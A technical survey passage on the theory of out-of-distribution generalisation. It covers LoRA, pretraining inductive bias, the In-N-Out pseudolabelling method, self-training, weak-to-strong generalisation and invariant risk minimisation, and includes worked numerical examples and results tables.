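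In Kumar and colleagues' regression theorem, a head that is much too large has a large φ, just like one that is too small. An oversized head does less harm in classification, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the predicted class. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions with similar confidence was 64% for the two-stage method and 53% for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the scores by a constant fitted on validation data reduced these gaps to 14% and 26%.

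The constant-kernel approximation is least reliable for small heads. If V = 0, it predicts no change in the features. In the first worked example, the head starts at zero, yet b₁ grows from 0.8 to 1.087, and that growth causes the OOD error. The approximation would predict v = 1 and no damage.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction added to it, the product of two thin matrices of rank r. One starts at zero and the other at random values with variance τ². Because LoRA trains so few parameters, one might expect it to preserve features better than full fine-tuning.

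Tomihari and Sato prove that for a linear feature map, in the constant-kernel approximation, LoRA behaves much like full fine-tuning. The part of the kernel that comes from the head and the frozen features is identical. The part that comes from changing the features is close to τ²r times its value under full fine-tuning, so low-rank training mostly slows down the change in the features relative to the head. For inputs of bounded length, the remaining difference is at most proportional to a chosen tolerance a, with probability at least

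1 − 4 exp(−(a² − a³)r/4).

This guarantee requires a large rank r. Because a² − a³ never exceeds 4/27 for positive a, the formula gives no positive probability at any tolerance when r is below 38. A tolerance of 0.1 with 95% probability requires a rank of nearly 2,000.

At low rank, the random matrix also removes the exact protection of S⊥. Two perpendicular unit-length inputs usually stop being perpendicular after multiplication by the matrix. Their overlap is then typically about 1/√r of an input's overlap with itself, or a quarter for r = 16. As a result, the features of inputs outside the training span also change, by random amounts unrelated to the task.

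In the RoBERTa experiments, LoRA moved the features by 19.2 on CB and 10.6 on RTE, compared with 22.1 and 21.6 for full fine-tuning. Probing first reduced the movement further, to 9.1 and 4.6. So the starting head made a substantial difference for both forms of training, and on these two data sets it mattered more than the restriction to low rank.

### How pretraining makes some features cheaper to use

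Kumar and colleagues take the pretrained features as given. The weights that produce those features can also differ in scale between layers, which affects what fine-tuning learns. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in diagonal linear networks. In these networks, each input coordinate has its own path to the output, and its overall weight β_j is the product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight, with separate paths for positive and negative values.

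Three numbers describe the starting weights. The overall scale before pretraining is c. The balance λ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the first layer starts out larger than the second. After pretraining, the second layer is reset to a common value γ. Let p_j be the weight that pretraining gave to coordinate j, and define

s_j = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p_j/c)²)) + γ².

When there are fewer fine-tuning examples than coordinates, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to the one with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on coordinate j is about β_j²/(2s_j) if |β_j| is far below s_j, and about ½|β_j|(log(4|β_j|/s_j) − 1) if |β_j| is far above s_j. The second expression is nearly proportional to |β_j|, so it favours solutions that use few coordinates.

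When c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the exact formula gives a weight of 1 a penalty of 0.23 on a coordinate with pretrained weight 1 and 2.95 on a coordinate that pretraining didn't use. Fine-tuning will therefore reuse the old feature if doing so fits the data. With λ = −0.999 the penalties are 3.3 and 6.4, so the bias towards old features is much weaker. If γ is large, s_j is almost the same for every coordinate and fine-tuning doesn't use what pretraining learned.

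Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of c, λ and γ gives both the preference for old features and the preference for few features at full strength. Which preference matters more depends on the task. In their calculations, pretraining used 10% of the coordinates. A small or negative λ raised the error when the new task needed all of those coordinates, but a smaller λ lowered it when the task needed only a tenth of them, because the network had to discard most of what it had learned. When pretraining data were scarce, a negative λ could help even with complete overlap, since it let fine-tuning correct badly learned features.

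The error formulas come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, but they agreed with simulations. They give the squared length of the weight error, ‖Δ‖², for inputs that vary equally in all directions, with no distribution shift. A small ‖Δ‖² also limits the OOD error under covariate shift. The reset gives every coordinate the same second-layer weight, so this setting has no equivalent of a probed head. A small γ can therefore be better than a large one here without contradicting the advantage of probing first.

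Anguita and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for fifty random pairs. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers improved accuracy on new images of the two classes, although the ranking of different amounts of shrinking was inconsistent. Scaling up all the weights reduced accuracy, and resetting the head with smaller weights helped at intermediate sample sizes. In the settings that helped, fine-tuning compressed the final layer's features into fewer dimensions, most of which were already present in the pretrained features.

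## Using auxiliary information and pseudolabels

Places without labels often have other data. A district in Africa may have no land-cover survey, for example, but satellites and weather stations record its temperature and rainfall. Xie and colleagues call such readily available extra data about each input "auxiliary information". A model can take it as a further input or learn to predict it during pretraining. In their theory, adding it as an input can raise the OOD error, while pretraining the model to predict it can't. Their method, In-N-Out, combines the two.

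### A linear model with a hidden variable

Let x be the input, with d coordinates, and let w = B⋆x be its k shared features. (In the theory of In-N-Out, w stands for features and θ for weights.) A hidden variable u, with m coordinates, influences both the label y and the auxiliary information z:

y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + ε, z = A⋆w + C⋆u.

The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², and the hidden variable u has mean zero and is independent of x. In the land-cover case, x could be the satellite's measurements, z the climate records, and u whatever affects both climate and vegetation but not the measurements. At test time x and u may have quite different distributions, but the coefficients stay the same. Without u, this is the multi-task model from the theory of pretraining, with each coordinate of z as one task.

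A model that sees only x can't predict the contribution of u, so its ID risk is at least σ² + σ_u², where σ_u² is the mean square of θ_u·u. If z has as many coordinates as u and C⋆ is invertible, then u = C⋆⁻¹(z − A⋆w), so y is a linear function of x and z plus ε, and adding z as an input removes the σ_u² term. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough labels, least squares on x and z has a lower ID risk than least squares on x alone, with high probability.

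### How an extra input can hurt

The counterexample has a single input x, uniform between −1 and 1, and a hidden variable (u₁, u₂), uniform on the unit disc. The auxiliary information is z₁ = x + u₁ and z₂ = u₂, and the label is y = z₁ + ε, where ε is noise. The best predictor therefore uses only z₁, but least squares on a finite noisy sample almost never gives z₂ a weight of exactly zero.

At test time, let u₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, and u₂ uniform between −R and R. A large R magnifies the effect of the small error in the weight of z₂. With σ² = 1 and 100 labels, the trace formula for least squares gives an error of about (2.3 + 1.3R²)/100 on top of the noise. The baseline, which ignores z, has an error of about 0.35 for every R. Using z lowers the error to 0.04 when R = 1 but raises it to 1.36 when R = 10.

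In this example, the relation between (x, z) and the label never changes, even though Xie and colleagues describe auxiliary inputs as potentially spurious. The harm comes from poor coverage and, for any fixed R, disappears as the number of labels grows. If the auxiliary input's relation to the label did change, the harm would persist even with more labels.

### Why predicting z is safe in the linear model

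The alternative is to pretrain a rank-k linear map from x to z, keep its feature map B̂, and fit a head on the labelled data. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that this method's expected OOD risk is no higher than the baseline's for any test distributions of x and u, given n ≥ m + d labelled examples and unlimited unlabelled ones.

With unlimited data, pretraining finds the product A⋆B⋆ exactly. As in the multi-task model, the learned features then span exactly the right space if z depends on every shared feature.

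Both models now fit a well-specified linear regression, and for both of them the contribution of u acts as extra label noise. Let the rows of X be the labelled inputs and let x′ be a test input. The expected squared errors of the baseline and the pretrained model, again leaving out the noise in the test label, are σ² + σ_u² times

x′ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x′ and x′ᵀB̂ᵀ(B̂XᵀXB̂ᵀ)⁻¹B̂x′.

To compare the two expressions, write XᵀX = GGᵀ with G square and invertible, and let x′ = Ga. The first becomes ‖a‖², and the second becomes the squared length of the projection of a onto the row space of B̂G. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the pretrained model does at least as well on every test input, and therefore on average under any test distribution. At test time u adds the same amount to both risks, because neither model uses z.

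For example, suppose XᵀX is diag(100, 1), the total noise variance is 1, and the only shared feature is (x₁ + x₂)/√2. On the input (0, 1), the expected squared error is 1 for the baseline and 0.0099 for the pretrained model. The pretrained model has learned that both coordinates have the same weight, so it can estimate that weight mostly from the first coordinate, which varies much more in training. On the input (1, 0), the errors are nearly equal, at 0.0100 for the baseline and 0.0099 for the pretrained model.

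The theorem doesn't bound the size of the error, and plain least squares is a weak baseline when d is close to n. The theorem also assumes that the features are exactly right. With limited unlabelled data, B̂ would be slightly wrong, and pretraining could then do harm, as Tripuraneni and colleagues noted for multi-task pretraining in general.

### The three steps of In-N-Out

After pretraining, the head still has to fit labels that both ε and u disturb. In-N-Out uses z to remove the disturbance from u:

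1. Train a model on the labelled ID examples that takes both x and z as inputs.
2. Pretrain a second model to predict z from x, using all the unlabelled data, ID and OOD.
3. Use the first model to pseudolabel the unlabelled ID inputs, then fine-tune the second model on the real labels and the pseudolabels together.

The final model takes only x. The first model never labels an OOD input, since z might mislead it there.

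Fine-tuning is hard to analyse, so the theory covers a simpler procedure. It freezes the pretrained features, trains the first model on those features and z, and fits the head to an unlimited number of pseudolabels without reusing the real labels. We can assume that the learned features equal w, since a new head can undo any invertible mixing of them. A pseudolabel then has the form γ_w·w + γ_z·z, and substituting for z turns it into

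(γ_w + A⋆ᵀγ_z)·w + (C⋆ᵀγ_z)·u.

The head takes only w as input. Because u has mean zero and is independent of w, its contribution averages out, and the head becomes γ_w + A⋆ᵀγ_z. Xie and colleagues show that this is the coefficient of w in a regression of the real labels on w and u. Pseudolabelling thus produces the same head as one would get by measuring the hidden variable on every labelled example.

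### Comparing a largest with a smallest singular value

Let the rows of W be the features of the labelled inputs, let the rows of U be their hidden variables, and let M = [W U]. Write ε for the list of training noises. The head's error is

(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(Uθ_u + ε)

after pretraining alone, while for In-N-Out it consists of the first k entries of (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀε. The second error vanishes as the noise does, but the first doesn't.

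To turn this into a theorem, Xie and colleagues need a lower bound on the error of pretraining alone and an upper bound on the error of In-N-Out. On a test input with features w′, pretraining alone mispredicts by (Uθ_u + ε)·ν, where ν = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w′. The smallest singular value of W(WᵀW)⁻¹ is 1/σ_max(W), so ν has length at least ‖w′‖/σ_max(W). For In-N-Out, the largest singular value of the corresponding matrix is 1/σ_min(M), so the mean squared error is at most σ²‖w′‖²/σ_min(M)². Lemma 3, which covers random matrices whose rows have a density, bounds σ_min(M) away from zero. A small-ball bound ensures that Uθ_u is rarely almost perpendicular to ν.

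The result is Theorem 2. If σ_u² > 0, then for every δ > 0 there are positive constants a and b such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the test input,

(excess OOD risk of In-N-Out) / (excess OOD risk of pretraining alone) ≤ σ²/(a − bσ²),

whenever a > bσ². The constants may depend on everything except the noise, so the ratio tends to zero as σ does.

The published proof mistakenly bounds |ε·ν| by a multiple of σ²‖ν‖. Chebyshev's inequality gives a multiple of σ‖ν‖, which would put a − bσ in the denominator. The stated form still follows from the inequality (p + q)² ≥ p²/2 − q², with p = Uθ_u·ν and q = ε·ν.

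Lemma 3 can give extremely small constants, so the theorem is informative mainly as a limit. For Gaussian x and u, however, the average of an inverse second-moment matrix is known exactly, and the ratio of the two expected excess errors is

σ²/(σ² + σ_u²) · (n − k − 1)/(n − k − m − 1)

on every test input, whatever the shift. With n = 1,000, k = 100, m = 10 and σ_u² = σ², pseudolabels halve the error. They increase it if σ_u² is below about 1% of σ², because the first model has to estimate m further weights and gets little in return.

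Both theorems assume linear relations, unlimited unlabelled data, densities for x and u, and an unchanged label rule. They also compare excess risks relative to the best predictor that uses x alone. If u varies much more at test time than in training, In-N-Out and every other model that ignores z can still have a large total error.

### Faces, crops and land cover

Xie and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with networks that were standard around 2020.

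- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict the gender label from 2,000 labelled images of people without hats, and the OOD images show people with hats. The auxiliary information consists of seven annotated attributes, such as a moustache or heavy makeup.
- In the cropland task, a model decides whether a satellite image shows mostly cropland. About 7,000 labelled images come from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the OOD images from Indiana and Kentucky. The auxiliary information is the location and three vegetation-related bands.
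- In the land-cover task, a model assigns a time series of satellite measurements to one of six classes, such as savanna or grassland. About 16,000 labelled examples come from outside Africa, and the OOD examples from Africa. The auxiliary information is climate data.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CelebA, ID | CelebA, OOD | Cropland, ID | Cropland, OOD | Land cover, ID | Land cover, OOD |
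|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without z | 90.5 | 72.6 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| z as an input | 92.4 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| Pretraining to predict z | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| In-N-Out | 93.4 | 79.4 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 |
| In-N-Out and another round of self-training | 93.8 | 80.4 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 77.1 | 62.6 |

Using z as an input raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy on both satellite tasks. Pretraining to predict z raised OOD accuracy on all three data sets, as Theorem 1 would suggest. Adding pseudolabels raised OOD accuracy on the satellite tasks by only 0.3 and 0.5 points, less than the uncertainty of the measurements. The pseudolabels helped most clearly in distribution, raising ID accuracy on land cover from 72.5% to 77.4%, compared with 80.5% for a model trained on 160,000 real labels. The linear theory doesn't predict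 an ID gain of that size over pretraining alone. It also predicts that pretraining will beat the baseline in distribution, but on land cover pretraining did worse than the baseline by more than three points.

The choice of auxiliary inputs made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues left the coordinates out of the cropland inputs and kept the vegetation data, ID accuracy was close to the baseline's and OOD accuracy was 1.5% above it. Coordinates help a model interpolate between places in the training data, but a new region's coordinates lie outside the training range, like the large values of u₂ in the counterexample. On CelebA, by contrast, ID and OOD accuracy tended to rise together across 100 random sets of auxiliary inputs (correlation 0.72).

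An ablation on land cover varied the mix of ID and OOD inputs used for pretraining, with the total fixed at about a quarter of the usual amount. OOD accuracy was 57.7% with only ID inputs, 59.3% with only OOD inputs and 59.8% with a mixture. The 90% intervals are about ±1 to 1.5 points, so this is moderate evidence that unlabelled OOD data matter. On cropland, where the shift is smaller, the differences were not significant. The theory does not explain any difference, since a linear map fitted to unlimited ID data already has the right row space. The OOD inputs probably helped because a nonlinear network can learn features that work only in regions covered by its training data.

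### Pseudolabelling the test inputs themselves

Theorem 2 does not cover the last row of the table, because the extra round also pseudolabels OOD inputs. Training a model on its own predictions for such inputs can reinforce its mistakes, so theorists have looked for conditions under which this training corrects them.

One condition is that the shift happens in small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, consider linear classifiers that keep most inputs at least a margin of 1/R away from the decision boundary. If every input moves by at most ρ < 1/R in one step, the old classifier still labels most inputs correctly, and a new classifier trained on those labels can restore the margin. Its loss is at most

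2/(1 − ρR) × (old loss) + α⋆ + a sampling term,

where α⋆ is the lowest loss that any of the classifiers achieves after the step. Over several steps the factors multiply. For moves of half the margin the factor is 4, and the bound for an initial loss of 1% reaches 64% after two steps, even with unlimited data. Kumar, Ma and Liang construct a case where the loss really does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps, so better proofs alone won't fix this.

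Gradual self-training did better in experiments than the theory guarantees. "Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation" trained a classifier to predict gender from American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on new portraits from those years but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this to 77%, and self-training through the years in between raised it to 84%. Without regularisation, the gradual method also reached only 77%. In theory, regularisation matters here even with unlimited data, because the old classifier already fits its own pseudolabels perfectly. Training on them need not change the classifier unless regularisation forces the new one to restore the margin.

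A second condition concerns the geometry of each class. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two inputs neighbours if small changes or augmentations can make them coincide. They assume expansion, which means that any small enough set of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set itself. A student that fits the pseudolabels while giving neighbours the same label then has an error of at most

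2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudolabels) + 2cμ/(c − 1),

where μ is the share of inputs that small changes can carry into another class. With c = 6 and pseudolabels that are wrong 15% of the time in every class, the bound is 6% + 2.4μ. The reason is that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. To repeat the mistakes, the student would have to contradict the pseudolabels of all those neighbours. The theorem applies to deep networks, but it requires the pseudolabels to be wrong on less than a third of each class in the test distribution, which is a lot to ask after a severe shift.

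*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) drops that requirement. The teacher may be wrong on every test input, as long as within each training subpopulation (such as one breed of dog) it predicts the right class more often than any other by a margin of γ. If each training subpopulation together with its test counterpart satisfies expansion with c ≥ 2, and no subpopulation becomes more than r times as common at test time, the student's OOD error is at most 24rμ/γ. With r = 1 and γ = 0.8 the bound is 30μ, which is useful only if μ is well below 1%. The expansion assumption resembles the connectivity condition for contrastive learning and is about as hard to check.

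These expansion theorems describe the best possible student but not how training produces it. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that if the useful augmentations are rare, labels may spread from training to test inputs only after very many samples, and a real training run may stop long before that.

Self-training can stop a classifier from using spurious features. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, study linear classifiers on test data where one group of features is Gaussian and unrelated to the label. They prove that self-training drives the weights of these features to zero if the remaining features form well-separated clusters and the starting classifier is reasonably accurate. The starting classifier matters because self-training rewards confident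 predictions, and a classifier that uses only the spurious feature can become more confident by increasing its weight. For less extreme cases, Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, attribute self-training's problems to confidence that no longer matches accuracy after a shift. They smooth the pseudolabels with an average of the model's earlier predictions, and report improvements of 8% to 16%.

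Pseudolabels that are too noisy to train on can still help choose between models. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, fits kernel ridge regression with a range of penalties on one half of the labelled data. A separate model, fitted to the other half with a very small penalty, pseudolabels the test inputs, and Wang selects the candidate that agrees best with those pseudolabels. In one simulation with three penalties, the medium one was best on the training distribution, with an excess error of 0.013 against 0.021 for the smallest. The smallest was best on the test distribution, with 0.017 against 0.024, so ordinary validation on training-like data would have picked the wrong model. Wang proves that selection by pseudolabels reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. The method works because random errors in the pseudolabels largely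 cancel when one compares candidates, and the small penalty limits the systematic errors, which don't cancel. Unlike the method of Ma and colleagues, it doesn't need a bound on the density ratio.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In recent work, the model that supplies the labels (the teacher) is often smaller or less capable than the model that learns from them (the student). When the student still outperforms the teacher, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They study it partly because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

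Several explanations of weak-to-strong generalisation don't involve distribution shift. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student with a suitable ridge penalty can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too small. According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), a student can reach the minimax rate even when the teacher's error doesn't fall as its training set grows. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's expected advantage to how much its predictions differ from the teacher's. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a nonlinear convolutional student with a linear teacher. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but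 training too long can undo part of the gain.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, do allow the inputs to shift. Their data contain a majority and a minority group, such as cows on grass and cows in the desert. The minority's share is η_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data, η_u in the inputs that the teacher pseudolabels for the student, and η_t at test time. Both models fit linear heads on frozen features, and the label rule is the same for everyone. The formulas are simplest if the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and pseudolabels are plentiful. Up to a common factor, the excess errors in the high-dimensional limit are then

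p + D(η_t − η_ℓ)² for the teacher and 1 + D(η_u − η_ℓ)² for the student.

Here D measures how far apart the groups lie in the teacher's features, and p ≥ 2 is the number of features the teacher uses for each feature the label depends on. Suppose p = 2, D = 20, η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_t = 0.5. The teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if η_u is also 0.4, but 2.8 if η_u is 0.1. The student always has lower error than the teacher when its inputs have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data, but it can have higher error otherwise, even with unlimited pseudolabels.

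This supports pseudolabelling only ID inputs, as In-N-Out does, although In-N-Out's first model has extra inputs instead of being weaker. A less obvious consequence is that making the student's inputs more balanced can reduce the student's advantage. Liu, Dong and Lei observed this on four image data sets when at most 5% of the teacher's training data were minority examples. They suggest retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

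A change in the mix of groups is a mild shift. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a teacher trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to label corrupted ones, then trained a stronger student on those labels. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of 19 types of corruption. Their remedy uses several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without using any true labels.

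Some students do much better than this on unfamiliar tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a language model learned only mathematics from a smaller expert, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 26.3 to 27.0, while ordinary distillation from the expert lowered it to 25.9. The theorem of Liu, Dong and Lei does not cover a change of task, such as the move from mathematics to science questions.

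## Finding features whose relation to the label stays the same

Almost all the guarantees so far assume that the label rule is the same in training and at test time. Models often rely on spurious features, whose relation to the label differs between the two. Most photographs of cows have a green background, so a classifier that has learned to recognise pastures will fail on a cow on a beach. More photographs of the same kind won't help. Photographs from several environments, such as different countries, might help, because the link between cows and green backgrounds varies between them while the link between cows and their shape doesn't.

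### Direct causes as stable predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that a quantity y equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. Changing anything except the mechanism that produces y, even the causes themselves, leaves this equation intact, so a regression of y on its direct causes has the same weights and error distribution in every environment. In a regression of y on its effects, the weights or the error distribution usually change between environments.

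To find the direct causes of the label, the method tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relation to the label in every environment. It keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. The set of direct causes passes with at least a probability the user chooses, say 95%, so there is at least that probability that every variable kept is a direct cause. This guarantee still holds if the environments are too similar, but many subsets then pass and the method may miss some or all of the direct causes.

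The number of subsets doubles with each variable, and individual pixels don't cause labels in any useful sense. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore look for a learned feature map with the same kind of stability. One of their examples has a cause x₁ and an effect x₂:

x₁ = N(0, s), y = x₁ + N(0, s), x₂ = y + N(0, 1).

N(0, s) stands for fresh Gaussian noise of variance s, and s differs between environments. Least squares on equal amounts of data with s = 10 and s = 20 gives x₁ a weight of 0.06 and x₂ a weight of 0.94. In a new environment with s = 0.1, this predictor has a mean squared error of 0.88, while using x₁ itself as the prediction gives an error of 0.1. The test of Peters and colleagues would reject x₁ because the noise in y changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average label for given feature values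 stays the same.

### The objective and its practical penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a feature map g and a head v that

minimise Σ_e L_e(v∘g), where v is an optimal head on g in every training environment e.

Here L_e is the risk in environment e. If the relation between a feature and the label varies across environments, the best head varies too, so no single head can satisfy the constraint.

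Checking the constraint means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, absorbs the head into the predictor f, multiplies f by a number w, and penalises the slope of the risk at w = 1:

Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ (dL_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

For squared loss the slope is 2(E[f²] − E[fy]). In the example above, the least-squares predictor has a slope of 0.59 where s = 10 and −0.59 where s = 20, so its predictions are too large in the first environment and too small in the second. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training doesn't correct them, but the sum of their squares is positive. For the predictor x₁, both slopes are zero.

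### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test time.

When shape and colour point to different labels in the pooled training data, the colour is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule in training therefore always follows the colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

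| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network, IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Network without access to colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The penalty works here because the relation between colour and the label differs between the two environments. With labels of ±1 and squared loss, the best prediction from colour alone is ±0.8 in the first environment and ±0.6 in the second. The best prediction from shape alone is ±0.5 in both.

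However, the 66.9% overstates how well the method works. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings using accuracy in the test environment, which a developer wouldn't have. In Kamath and colleagues' own experiments with squared loss, choosing the settings from the training environments gave a model that was worse at test time than always predicting zero.

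### How many environments linear models need

For linear models there is a positive theorem. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of stable variables plus noise ε, and the input x is a linear mixture of these stable variables and others. The other variables may be correlated with the noise in different ways in different environments. Some weight vector w⋆ recovers the stable part of the label from x. Let B be a linear feature map of rank r on d inputs, let w = Bᵀv be the learned weights, and let Δ = w − w⋆. Setting the gradient with respect to the head to zero shows that v is optimal in environment e exactly when

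B(Σ_e Δ − E_e[xε]) = 0.

So for each environment, B maps the vector in brackets to zero. B maps only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero. The theorem assumes that the environments are diverse enough for these vectors to span more than d − r dimensions whenever Δ ≠ 0. Δ must therefore be zero, and the learned weights are the stable weights in every environment, including new ones.

Almost any collection of more than d − r + d/r environments is diverse enough. For d = 10,000 and r = 100, that is more than 10,000 environments, while common benchmarks have about four.

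Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for a classification model in which the labels are ±1 and all features are Gaussian. For a given label, the stable features have the same mean in every environment, while the means of d_e other features depend on the environment. With more than d_e environments, every linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint uses none of these environmental features, except in degenerate cases. With d_e environments or fewer and linearly independent means, some solution uses them, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than a solution that uses only the stable features.

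For example, suppose there is one stable feature with mean y and two environmental features with mean y·(2, 1) in the first environment and y·(1, 2) in the second. All variances are 1. The sum of the environmental features, divided by √2, has mean 2.12y in both environments, so the same head is optimal in both. A classifier that uses this sum and the stable feature is 99.0% accurate in training, compared with 84.1% for the stable feature alone, so IRM ranks it higher. If the environmental features have mean y·(−2, −1) at test time, this classifier's accuracy falls to 6.8%. A third training environment with mean y·(2, −1) would have revealed the problem, because the scaled sum has a mean of only 0.71y there.

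Kamath and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why two environments were enough for the digits. It assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the head can be any function, so a feature map only sorts the inputs into groups, and there are finitely many ways to do that. If the probabilities also vary analytically with the environment's parameters, almost any two environments identify the invariant predictors. (An analytic function is fixed everywhere by its values on a small interval.) If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments can be too few.

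### Passing the test without being invariant

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, which is a much weaker test than checking whether any other head would help. Kamath and colleagues change the numbers in the digits example so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test time. The exact objective still selects shape alone, but IRMv1 with a very large λ selects a predictor that outputs ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they don't. This predictor relies on colour more than the one from ordinary training does. Half its mean squared error at test time is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone.

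Adding more environments doesn't fix this. The condition E[f²] = E[fy] is linear in the share of images where colour and label disagree, so a predictor that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them. The faulty predictor therefore satisfies it even in the test environment. In this case the fault affects only confidence, since all three predictors choose the class by shape and are therefore 90% accurate. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on such images, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

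The exact constraint, by contrast, can be too strict when applied to real samples. In one calculation, shifting the agreement rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, ruled out every predictor except the one that always outputs zero.

For nonlinear feature maps, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a more serious failure. Draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of training inputs in the space of environmental features. Inside the balls, the feature map outputs only the stable features. Outside them it outputs everything, and the head is the one that ordinary training would choose. In high dimensions nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies close to a sphere around its mean, so slightly larger balls miss at most a fraction

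p = exp(−d_e (c − 1)²/8)

of the training inputs, where c is the squared radius divided by d_e, for c between 1 and 2 and unit variances. With d_e = 1,000 and c = 1.5, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. No realistic data set would contain an input that reveals the difference from a truly invariant predictor.

The penalty on this predictor shrinks like p², while the reduction in training risk from using all the features outside the balls shrinks only like p, so the penalised objective can favour it over the invariant predictor. If the test environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every test input falls outside the balls. The predictor then behaves like one produced by ordinary training, and it can be wrong more than 97% of the time if the correlations reverse. This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. It still rules out any guarantee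 based only on a low value of the objective.

### Why ordinary training uses features it doesn't need

In the coloured digits, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so we'd expect a network to use it. But networks also use backgrounds when the object's shape completely determines the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains this with linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, where the stable features predict the label perfectly and the spurious feature takes only two values.

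One cause is geometric. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Large data sets contain a greater number of difficult examples, so they need longer weight vectors. The few examples that contradict the spurious feature, such as cows on sand, are less likely to include difficult ones.

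Suppose the stable feature is at least 1 in size and always has the sign of the label, and the spurious feature is ±1.5. In the majority group the signs agree, and the hardest example has a stable value of 1. In the small minority group they disagree, and the hardest example has a stable value of 6. The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1, but the weights (0.31, 0.46) also meet this condition and have a length of 0.55, so the classifier uses them. A test example with a stable value of 1 and a reversed spurious feature then gets a score of −0.38 and is misclassified.

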